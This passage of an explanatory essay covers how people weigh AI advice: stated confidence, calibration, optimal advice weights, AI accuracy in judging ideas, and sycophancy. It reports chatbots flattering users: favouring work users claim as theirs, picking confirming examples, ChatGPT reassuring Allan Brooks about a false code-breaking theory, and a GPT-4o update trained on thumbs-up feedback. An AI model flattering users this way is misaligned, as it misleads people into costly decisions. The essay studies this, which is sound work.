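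This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of perceived expertise. GPT-5 and the human advisers differed in what they knew and how much they wrote, as well as in what people believed they were. Maier and colleagues told people the source of the advice, but their chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote about 65. People rated the chatbot as more rational only after reading its advice, so the rating could reflect the advice itself as much as a belief about AI.

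*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only whether a chatbot was labelled as an AI in live conversations about a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, and nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it. But the label may have given people little new information, because most people can recognise a chatbot without one.

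A stronger test would convince half the participants that the same chatbot was a person, but this is becoming difficult. Nearly half the learners in the experiment by Morris and Maes correctly doubted that a human had written their feedback. In the donation experiment, 36% of the people who were talking to a human didn't believe they were.

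## How users read a model's stated confidence

A baker planning a second shop may find "This is strong" more convincing than "I think this could be strong", whoever wrote it, even though the two verdicts are much the same. Psychologists studied this effect in human advisers, including witnesses in court, long before chatbots existed.

Jarrett (2007) reports in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* that Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some uncertainty. In half the versions, the witness also wrongly said that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony didn't contain this mistake, but less credible when it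 did.

That is only about 12 students per version, but a second experiment with 103 people had a similar result. Participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one, and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain one more credible. Tenney and her colleagues concluded in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) that people judge a source partly by its calibration, the match between how sure it sounds and how often it is right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later argued that people rely on confidence because they assume it indicates accuracy, and stop doing so once they have evidence about the source's calibration.

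People also consider whether the speaker had good reason to be confident. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, found that confident speakers who turned out to be wrong regained trust if their evidence had been strong, as when a witness mistakes a suspect for an identical twin, while those who turned out to be right lost trust if their evidence had been weak.

All of this depends on someone discovering the mistake or the weak evidence, and the baker may never discover either. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who didn't learn the correct answers relied on an always-wrong chatbot as much as on an always-right one.

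### When an expert admits doubt

Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) proposed that the effect of confidence on persuasion depends on the source's expertise. In three experiments, consumers read persuasive messages, such as a restaurant recommendation, from an expert or a non-expert who sounded either certain or uncertain. Sounding certain made non-experts more persuasive but experts less so. They proposed that people expect experts to be sure and non-experts to be unsure, and pay more attention to a message when its source does the opposite.

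If people already think of a chatbot as an expert, this result would mean that admitting doubt could make it more persuasive. The baker might read "I'm not certain, but this looks strong" as an expert's caution and trust the judgment more, even though the hedge was meant to make her careful.

But the result didn't hold up when Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the restaurant experiment with a larger sample of 1,018 people (*Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, 2024). Experts were 0.28 standard deviations more persuasive when they sounded certain (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52). For non-experts the difference was 0.10, which could be due to chance. It is therefore safer to assume that doubt makes an expert slightly less persuasive.

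Readers don't all respond to stated confidence in the same way. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people a short test of whether they stop to question an answer that comes to mind easily. People who did badly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify it. Advisers who made several predictions also seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if their average confidence was lower. This suggests that a chatbot that states 90% confidence in every answer would impress people less than one that states high confidence in some answers and low confidence in others.

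### Ten verdicts at "90% sure"

Suppose the baker asks a chatbot to check ten claims in her plan. Its stated confidence in each claim is 90%, and she then investigates all ten.

| Claim the chatbot was "90% sure" was correct | What she found |
|---|---|
| The oven needs a three-phase power supply | Correct |
| The lease allows tables outside | Wrong |
| Rye flour costs more than wheat flour | Correct |
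| The nearest rival closes at two | Correct |
| The council charges for collecting waste | Correct |
| The late bus stops outside | Wrong |
| The shop front faces south | Correct |
| The supplier delivers on Mondays | Correct |
| The previous tenant sold food | Wrong |
| The cellar is dry enough for flour | Correct |

A well-calibrated adviser would be right about nine times in ten at this level of confidence. The chatbot was right in seven of its ten verdicts, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points. Ten verdicts are too few to be sure of that, though, because a perfectly calibrated adviser would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

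Researchers usually average the error across several levels of confidence. If the chatbot had also been "60% sure" of ten other claims and right about five, its error at that level would be 10 points. The average error over all 20 verdicts, weighted by the number at each level, would be 15 points. This weighted average is called the expected calibration error, and the best score is zero.

Confidence needs more than good calibration to be useful. If nine of the ten claims in the table had been correct, "90% sure" would have been perfectly calibrated, but the baker still wouldn't have known which claim to check. She also needs the chatbot to sound surer when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call discrimination. They measure it by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer came with more confidence. A score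 of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### What a model knows and what readers think it knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used both measures to compare a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some were multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science and the humanities, and the rest were short-answer trivia questions.

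Participants saw only the model's words, but the researchers could also measure the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". In one illustration, the model's internal confidence is 46% while a reader's is 95%.

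In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely the answers were to be right. Their estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence, on the multiple-choice questions mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and type of question | Discrimination, model's internal confidence | Discrimination, readers' confidence |
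|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The choice of questions probably exaggerated the readers' overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A reader who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on everyday questions would have looked overconfident here. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because expecting too much of every answer equally wouldn't stop them from ranking the answers correctly. The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

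In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The explanations also came in three lengths. The long ones had about 60 to 115 words, the short ones had about 24 to 34, and the shortest had about nine, giving only the answer and the statement of confidence.

Readers' confidence rose with both the model's stated confidence and the length of its explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the shortest). A page about footfall and margins could therefore make the baker more confident in a chatbot's verdict without helping her judge whether it's right.

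The first of these effects may be partly due to worse arguments, as well as to wording such as "I am not completely sure". To produce the doubtful versions, the researchers told the model to say that it wasn't sure, and it sometimes argued less well as a result. In the doubtful answer to a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the model suggested that the carts might then move in different directions, which is impossible.

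Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. From the second experiment, they kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer that the model gave a low probability. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of the ordinary explanations. According to UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers says developers can train models to give such explanations. But the experiment didn't use such a model, and participants saw "I am sure" and "I am not sure" regardless of the model's internal confidence. People might learn to pay more attention to a model's expressions of doubt if these were reliable.

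Matched wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those same questions were right 39% of the time. Learning that answer A is doubtful doesn't show whether B, C or D is right. But if a chatbot's figure for the baker's rent is marked as uncertain, she can check the lease.

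The experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show whether people read more confidence into an AI's explanation than into the same explanation from a colleague.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional LLM-based search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The improvement seems to have come from accepting fewer of its wrong answers, though people still accepted too many. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

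This doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's not clear", since one effect can be statistically significant when a slightly smaller one isn't. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which measured how often people would rely on an answer after various opening phrases, gives a reason to doubt that it does. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after either "I'm not sure, maybe it's" or the impersonal "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". The "maybe" in both phrases may have mattered more than the pronoun.

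Other small changes in wording made a large difference. Reliance was 88% after "I'm sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the figures are rough. But if a model uses "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" interchangeably, readers may rely on it more after one phrase than the other, even when its internal confidence is the same.

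### Doubt in the wrong place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared well-placed and badly placed hedges (expressions of doubt). When the researchers added hedges only to the AI's incorrect messages, people accepted 34% of those messages, compared with 59% without hedges. Acceptance of the AI's correct messages hardly changed (74%, compared with 79%).

An ordinary chatbot has no such list of its own mistakes. In a second version, the system added hedges when it estimated that its uncertainty was high, so it also hedged some correct messages. Hedges lowered how confident the AI seemed about equally whether the message was wrong (from 86 to 34 on a scale from 0 to 100) or right (from 88 to 35). They also made people less inclined to believe the correct messages.

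The system also failed to hedge some of its mistakes. People accepted these 62% of the time, compared with 56% when the AI never hedged. The rise is small and may be due to chance, but it has a plausible explanation. Once a chatbot has hedged its answers about the rent and the opening hours, the baker may assume that it is sure of everything else. A model could avoid this by deliberately hedging more than its confidence warrants, but that would cast doubt on more of its correct answers.

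### A confident accusation of lying

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that a more confident AI seemed to persuade people less. The 373 participants read short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation and rated each from −50 (very confident that it was a lie) to +50 (very confident that it was true). With each account they saw a score on the same scale from a fictitious AI lie detector, whose confidence the researchers varied at random. The researchers told some participants that the detector was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate.

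When the detector called an account a lie, people's answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than its score, but when it called an account true, they were only 5 points closer to "lie". The gap grew with the detector's confidence when it called an account a lie, but didn't change reliably with confidence when it called one true.

Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest, hesitate to call anyone a liar and overrate their own ability to spot lies. On average, even participants with the 89% detector rated their own performance slightly above the detector's. They would have done better by copying it, since their discrimination score was 0.76 and the detector's was 0.90.

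However, the distance between a reader's rating and the AI's score is a poor measure of the AI's influence, because an extreme score leaves more room to differ. Suppose one reader doubts an account and would rate it −30 without the AI, while another believes it and would rate it +50. Both then move halfway towards the AI's score, whatever that score is.

| Detector's score | Doubting reader's answer | Believing reader's answer | Average distance from the detector |
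|---|---|---|---|
| +5 (hesitantly "true") | −12.5 | 27.5 | 20 |
| +45 (confidently "true") | 7.5 | 47.5 | 20 |
| −5 (hesitantly "lie") | −17.5 | 22.5 | 20 |
| −45 (confidently "lie") | −37.5 | 2.5 | 27.5 |

The distances grow with confidence only for accusations, which is the pattern Loconte and colleagues found. This happens even though both readers always give the detector a weight of 0.5, because they start out leaning slightly towards belief. The confident accusation even leaves both readers 20 points closer to "lie" than the hesitant one does.

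The experiment therefore shows that people fall well short of fully accepting a confident accusation, but it doesn't show that confidence makes an accusation less persuasive. The accusation was also just a score on a slider, with no argument to read, and the experiment had no human accuser to compare with the AI.

### Scoring "this idea is promising"

The baker could score the ten claims in her plan because each was either correct or wrong. "I'm 90% sure this idea is promising" is harder to score, partly because "promising" has no agreed meaning. An investor might call a shop promising if it had a 30% chance of large profits. About 70% of such shops would never make them, so one disappointing shop would be poor evidence that the verdict was wrong.

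The same vagueness affects the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues could read off the probability of answer A because the question had four possible answers, one of them right. A researcher could ask a model whether its verdict of "promising" was true and read off the probability of "yes", but that number would be hard to interpret without knowing what would make the verdict true. A single figure also doesn't show which part of the plan is in doubt. One of the displays tested in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) shows uncertainty for separate components of the reasoning, which would at least let the baker see whether the uncertainty was about the rent or the demand for rye bread.

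A verdict is easier to score if it names an event and a date, such as "I'm 90% sure the second shop will still be open in two years." The Brier score, the measure of error that Logg and colleagues used, runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). This forecast scores 0.02 if the shop is open and 1.62 if it has closed. A perfectly calibrated adviser would still score 1.62 on about one in ten such forecasts, so judging the chatbot's calibration would take forecasts about many shops and at least two years.

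The verdict can also change the outcome. If the chatbot calls the plan weak because of the rent, and the baker negotiates a lower rent and her shop succeeds, the verdict will look wrong even though it was right about the original plan. If she gives up, there is no outcome to score. Suppose a chatbot calls 100 plans promising and 100 weak, and the owners open 80 shops from the first group and 10 from the second. Researchers could check 80 favourable verdicts but only 10 unfavourable ones, and those 10 would come from owners who had a reason to ignore the chatbot or had already fixed what it criticised.

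Researchers can avoid waiting to see whether the shop succeeds by comparing the chatbot's verdicts with those of experienced bakers or lenders. "90% sure" would then mean that such people would agree with the chatbot nine times in ten, but they might all be wrong about whether the shop will succeed.

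## How accurate AI judgments of ideas are, and what weight they deserve

One half is the right weight for advice from a peer, but it is a special case of a more general rule. Suppose the baker's forecasts of Saturday's customers are typically off by 20. If neither she nor her adviser tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, she will do best to give the adviser this weight:

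best weight = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

The error variance is the square of the typical error (strictly, the error's standard deviation), so hers is 20² = 400. A colleague who forecasts as well as she does deserves a weight of 400 / (400 + 400) = 0.50. An AI that is typically off by 15 deserves a weight of 400 / (400 + 225) = 0.64.

The rule comes from minimising the variance of her final answer. If she gives the AI a weight of w, that variance is (1 − w)² × 400 + w² × 225. Her answer keeps too much of her own error if w is too low, and takes on too much of the AI's if w is too high. The variance is smallest at w = 0.64.

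| Adviser's typical error | Best weight on the adviser | Typical error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.31 | 16.6 |
| 20 (the colleague) | 0.50 | 14.1 |
| 15 (the AI) | 0.64 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 8.9 |

Giving an AI more weight than a peer can therefore be correct. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, labeling advice as coming from an algorithm raised its weight by 0.10 to 0.16. An AI whose typical error is a quarter smaller than a peer's deserves 0.14 more weight (0.64 instead of 0.50), so a label effect of that size would be about right. Small mistakes in the weight also add little error. If the baker gave the AI a weight of only 0.50, her typical error would be 12.5 instead of 12.

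The assumption that errors are unrelated matters more. An AI given only the baker's written plan may repeat her mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on the AI rises to 0.77, because her forecast adds less new information. But the combined forecast is typically off by 14.4, hardly better than the AI's 15 alone.

### Ideas that an experiment can test

Whether an AI's judgment deserves a weight of 0.64 or 0.31 depends on how accurate it is, which is easiest to measure in fields where ideas can be tested, such as machine learning, the building of programs that learn from data. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for jobs such as spotting toxic comments and predicting taxi fares, half meant to improve the program and half to make it worse. Five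 models then predicted the effect of each change.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five models, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, though some of that success may come from recognising which changes were supposed to do harm. Its predictions captured about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). If results follow a bell curve, someone who picked the idea it rated highest from a long list would get about 70% of the gain that the best idea offers. For Kimi K3, the weakest model, the figure is 36%. Accuracy also varied by task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

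Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved a program by two units, for instance, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But a person asking for a verdict has the prediction and wants to know the result. The same figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one unit, the real gain averaged about 0.8 (0.49 / 0.61, where 0.61 is the slope of its predictions against the results), so a person relying on its predictions would expect somewhat too much.

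That experiment had no human forecasters. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts on eight machine-learning problems. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and a separate AI wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one specialised chip. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), where a ratio of 2 means matching the expert's score with half the computing time.

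This is strong evidence that a model can choose experiments well when it has a clear problem and quick, reliable scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the problems, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts could see their scores. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

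The baker, by contrast, wants a verdict before she tries anything. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models' errors were about halfway between those from guessing that each score would equal the last one and the lowest level that random variation allows. So a model that beats experts when it can test its ideas may still be only moderately good at judging ideas before testing them.

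### Forecasts in economics and the natural sciences

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that researchers had registered for their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to forecast the results. The results came out after the models' training data ended. After an adjustment for chance variation in the studies themselves, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average squared error of 0.0145. Always predicting the average effect from the other studies would have given an error of 0.0323.

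Someone whose own forecasts were no better than that average should give the model's forecast a weight of 0.0323 / (0.0323 + 0.0145) = 0.69, if the errors are unrelated. The errors are probably related, since a surprising result would make both forecasts less accurate, and that is a reason to give the better forecast even more weight. The figures come from only 19 papers, and they don't show how much weight a specialist's forecast should get, because Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with economists.

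Vivalt also asked the model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges did so about that often, and wider ones went with larger errors. By contrast, *SciPredict* (2026) reports that models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in predicting the results of natural science experiments. The models predicted results about as well as human experts, who were right roughly 20% of the time. But the experts were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered impossible to predict.

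Two advisers with the same average accuracy can therefore deserve different weights on a given question. The expert who says "I can tell" deserves a weight far above one half, while one of those models saying the same thing deserved little extra weight. The natural-science test dates from April 2026 and doesn't cover the newest models, which may partly explain why its results differ from Vivalt's.

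### Proposals that only people can judge

Many ideas have no score to predict, and two people can disagree about whether a research proposal's question is worth asking. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate proposals in their field, then checked how often models preferred the same proposal in a pair as the researchers did. It is a different test from Jaffe and Sherburn's, which has a similar name.

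At first the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose after they discussed the proposals in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the researchers felt strongly and one proposal scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and nearly all the other models were close to chance.

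Suppose a researcher has no idea which of two such proposals is better. A colleague picks one and Fable 5 picks the other. If their mistakes are unrelated, the odds in favour of the colleague's choice are (77 / 23) × (40 / 60) ≈ 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. The researcher should go with the colleague's choice but still give the model's disagreement some weight, since the probability would be 77% without it.

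The 77% applies to clear cases, so it doesn't show that a colleague's opinion of a research idea is usually reliable. The 53% suggests that on ordinary proposals, a quick opinion from one colleague may be worth almost nothing. Agreement with experts is also a weaker standard than how an idea turns out when tested, because a model that rated a good but neglected idea highly would score lower if the experts had neglected it too.

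AI's accuracy on business ideas is even harder to estimate. Vivalt's forecasts are the closest evidence, because many of the trials measured how people respond to real programmes. But a trial averages the responses of many people, which smooths out individual luck. A single shop can fail because its owner falls ill or a rival opens next door, so a model that forecasts averages well could still predict poorly whether a particular shop will survive.

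### Feedback that people act on

Other studies have measured how AI feedback affects people's work, which is easier than measuring whether the feedback is right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 31,020 draft papers that scientists had posted online in the first half of 2024. The researchers emailed a link to AI comments to the scientists who wrote about half the drafts, and sent the rest nothing. Over the next month, the comments increased the number of revised versions by 12.55%.

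The effect was smaller than the percentage suggests. Few authors revise a posted draft in any given month, so the increase was 0.005 revisions per paper, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. Many authors may never have opened the link, which would make the average effect smaller than the effect on those who read the comments. On the other hand, any email about a draft might prompt its author to look at it again, and the trial had no group that received an email without comments.

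Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts judged AI reviews to be of good quality and sometimes preferred them to human ones. But their own trial can't show whether the AI's comments were correct, because it counts a revision as a success even if the author rewrote a sound argument because of a mistaken criticism. The feedback also came from 2024 models, so the trial provides little evidence about the accuracy of current ones.

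*Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback* (de Chantal, Beaty and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that AI verdicts can improve ideas. Models trained to judge ideas gave people feedback as they worked on solutions to practical problems or on sketches, in one experiment with 554 participants and another with 36,198 in a museum over a year. The feedback made people's work more original, and statistical analysis suggested that part of the gain came from changes in how original they thought their own ideas were.

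AI feedback can usefully change people's opinions of their own ideas. The AI label may not have caused the change, since feedback from a person might have had the same effect. Originality is also only part of what makes an idea good.

### Saying "I wrote this"

In the accuracy tests above, no user asked a model about their own work. But in Naveed and Fain's feedback test, GPT-5.4-mini's comments were usually more positive when the user claimed to have written the work. When the user denied having written it, the comments were more positive than those given with no mention of authorship 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the denial made no difference. The model's feedback therefore seems to have been too favorable to authors, with little sign that it was too negative about other people's work.

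Telling the model to put accuracy first reduced how often claiming authorship brought more positive comments, from 80% of comparisons to 64%. These percentages don't measure how much more positive the comments were, so a model that added one kind word to every author's feedback could score 100%. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

Models don't seem to favour their own ideas in the same way. Bansal and colleagues tested whether each model was more optimistic about changes it had proposed itself, and found an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Those models were predicting a score, which leaves less room for generosity than commenting on a poem. Still, the contrast suggests that tests without a user present may overstate how accurate a model will be when a user presents their own plan.

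### What praise from a generous judge is worth

The formula for the best weight assumes that the adviser is unbiased, but a generous judge is biased upward. The weight that a verdict such as "strong" or "weak" deserves depends on how often the adviser praises good ideas and how often it praises bad ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 100 business ideas are good. A colleague praises 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, and criticises the rest. A chatbot praises 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. The chatbot then praises 83% of all ideas, close to the 87% average that Cheng and colleagues found for models' clear verdicts on what users had done.

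| | Good ideas praised (of 20) | Bad ideas praised (of 80) | Chance the idea is good after praise | Chance the idea is good after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 12 | 16 | 12 / 28 = 43% | 8 / 72 = 11% |
| Chatbot | 19 | 64 | 19 / 83 = 23% | 1 / 17 = 6% |

If the colleague praises the baker's idea, it is more than twice as likely to be good as it was before the praise. The same praise from the chatbot raises that chance by only three percentage points, even though the chatbot praises nearly every good idea.

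Suppose people treat the chatbot's praise as they would a colleague's. The owners of the 83 ideas it praised would each believe their idea had a 43% chance of being good, so together they would expect about 36 good ideas, when there are only 19. If each were willing to borrow money when the chance was better than one in three, all 83 would borrow, 64 of them for bad ideas. If they knew that an idea the chatbot praised had only a 23% chance of being good, none would borrow. An owner can make this mistake without thinking that AI is especially expert, just by assuming that praise means the same thing whoever gives it.

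The chatbot's criticism, by contrast, is stronger evidence than the colleague's because the chatbot rarely criticises. The baker would be wrong to dismiss it just because she has heard that chatbots are unreliable. So it can be sensible to defer to a harsh verdict from a usually generous judge, but that doesn't excuse the Greek teachers who kept an AI's harsh mark when they had the correct answers in front of them.

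The baker can't look up these rates for her own chatbot. She could estimate them roughly by asking it about several plans whose outcomes she already knows, but the estimate would be misleading if the chatbot judges plans more favorably when she says they are hers.

### More confident but no closer to the truth

An adviser can also mislead without giving a verdict, by choosing examples that fit what the person already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* models this mathematically for someone who reasons perfectly but assumes the examples are a fair sample.

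Imagine 100 bakers who all think there is a 60% chance that corner sites do better than sites in the middle of a street. When a chatbot asks for their view, 60 of them say "corner" and 40 say "middle", in proportion to what they believe. A fair chatbot would describe shops picked at random, whatever the bakers answered. As they saw more examples, all 100 bakers would move towards whichever answer was true.

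An agreeable chatbot instead describes shops that one would expect to see if the baker's answer were right, so bakers who said "corner" hear about thriving corner shops and those who said "middle" hear about thriving shops in the middle of streets. Each baker updates correctly on what she hears and becomes nearly certain, but the group still splits 60 to 40, as it did before anyone consulted the chatbot. In the paper's notation, a hypothesis with probability p(h) before the conversation still has an average probability of p(h) afterwards. The examples depended only on what the bakers already believed, so they carried no information about where shops do well.

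The bakers are misled because they are wrong about how the chatbot chose the examples. This can happen even if every example is true and the bakers are neither vain nor prone to wishful thinking. A baker who knew that the chatbot was matching her answer would learn nothing from the examples and would stay at 60%.

The paper tests the argument with a puzzle. Its 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, participants told GPT-5.1 their current guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and saw another set of numbers. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" would learn nothing from 8, 10, 12 but would have to think again after 2, 8, 14.

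| How the AI chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 behaved much like the version told to confirm people's guesses. Its users became slightly surer, and about one in 17 found the rule. People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find it. They also became far less confident, which was appropriate, since 70% of them were still wrong. Deliberately contradicting people's guesses helped less than showing random examples, perhaps because it too depends on the person's guess.

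The puzzle was abstract, and participants had no reason to care about the answer. Also, 16% of those who saw random numbers gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. If the people who dropped out were the most confused, the true loss of confidence may have been larger. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison. A colleague who wants to be encouraging might choose examples in the same way, although a chatbot can supply many more of them in an evening.

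### Allan Brooks and three weeks of reassurance

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, told The New York Times in 2025 about a similar experience. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May 2025 and then suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT praised the idea, and over the following days it helped him build a theory around it and claimed that the theory could break the codes that protect banks and governments. Brooks wrote to security agencies and experts to warn them.

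He pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, and asked repeatedly whether he was delusional or whether the theory existed only within the conversation. ChatGPT reassured him each time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran the company's safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages. They classed 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement.

Each answer may have felt like one more confirmation. In the example above, praise from the colleague triples the odds that an idea is good, because the colleague praises good ideas three times as often as bad ones. If the baker treated three reassurances from a chatbot as praise from three separate colleagues, she would multiply her odds of 1 to 4 by 27 and conclude that her idea had an 87% chance of being good. But if the chatbot approves the second and third time for the same reasons as the first, the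 repeated answers add no evidence, and the chance is still 23%.

A theory like Brooks's also starts with much lower odds of being sound. If one in a million such theories is sound, praise from three colleagues who really had judged it separately would raise the chance to only 27 in a million.

Brooks sought other opinions. Four old friends were enthusiastic when he sent them screenshots, but his brother was alarmed and told him to snap out of it. By then, Milton writes, Brooks trusted the chatbot more than his brother. We can't tell how much of this trust came from believing he was talking to an expert machine, because ChatGPT was also agreeing with him at great length and explaining why his brother was wrong.

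He also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot, twice. The first time, he asked leading questions, and it replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked, which gave no indication of how likely that was. On 24 May he opened a new chat and described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical case. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%". He passed the two chatbots' messages back and forth for half an hour, until ChatGPT admitted that the discovery was false.

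Brooks had also switched to another company's model the first time, so switching alone clearly wasn't enough. The neutral question and the fresh conversation probably made the difference, although their effects can't be separated in this case. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that Brooks had already begun to doubt his ideas because none of the authorities he contacted had responded. He was therefore more open to Gemini's second verdict.

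Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. His experience was extreme, and it involved GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced with less flattering ones. But he could have tested one of his theory's claims without asking any chatbot for its opinion. One cryptography expert replied to his messages and sent him coded puzzles to solve. Solving them would have been better evidence for the theory than any number of reassurances from a chatbot, because a false theory can't decode a message.

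## How a model should praise, criticise and state its confidence

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model praised people too much, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT began uncritically praising virtually any idea, and even supported delusions.

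Late in training, a model like GPT-4o writes many replies. The developer's software scores them and trains the model to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory of users, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

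To see how a small addition can have this effect, suppose the model writes two replies to the baker's plan, one honest and one flattering, and each signal scores each reply from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Score with 10% weight on thumbs | Score with 30% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The honest reply scores higher overall when the thumbs signal has a weight of 10%, but the flattering one scores higher at 30%. At that weight, training would push the model towards flattery, even though the main signal still scores the honest reply higher and nobody at the company wanted a flattering model.

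OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But a test of what users like has the same weakness as the thumbs signal, since Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the version of a model that put accuracy first. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

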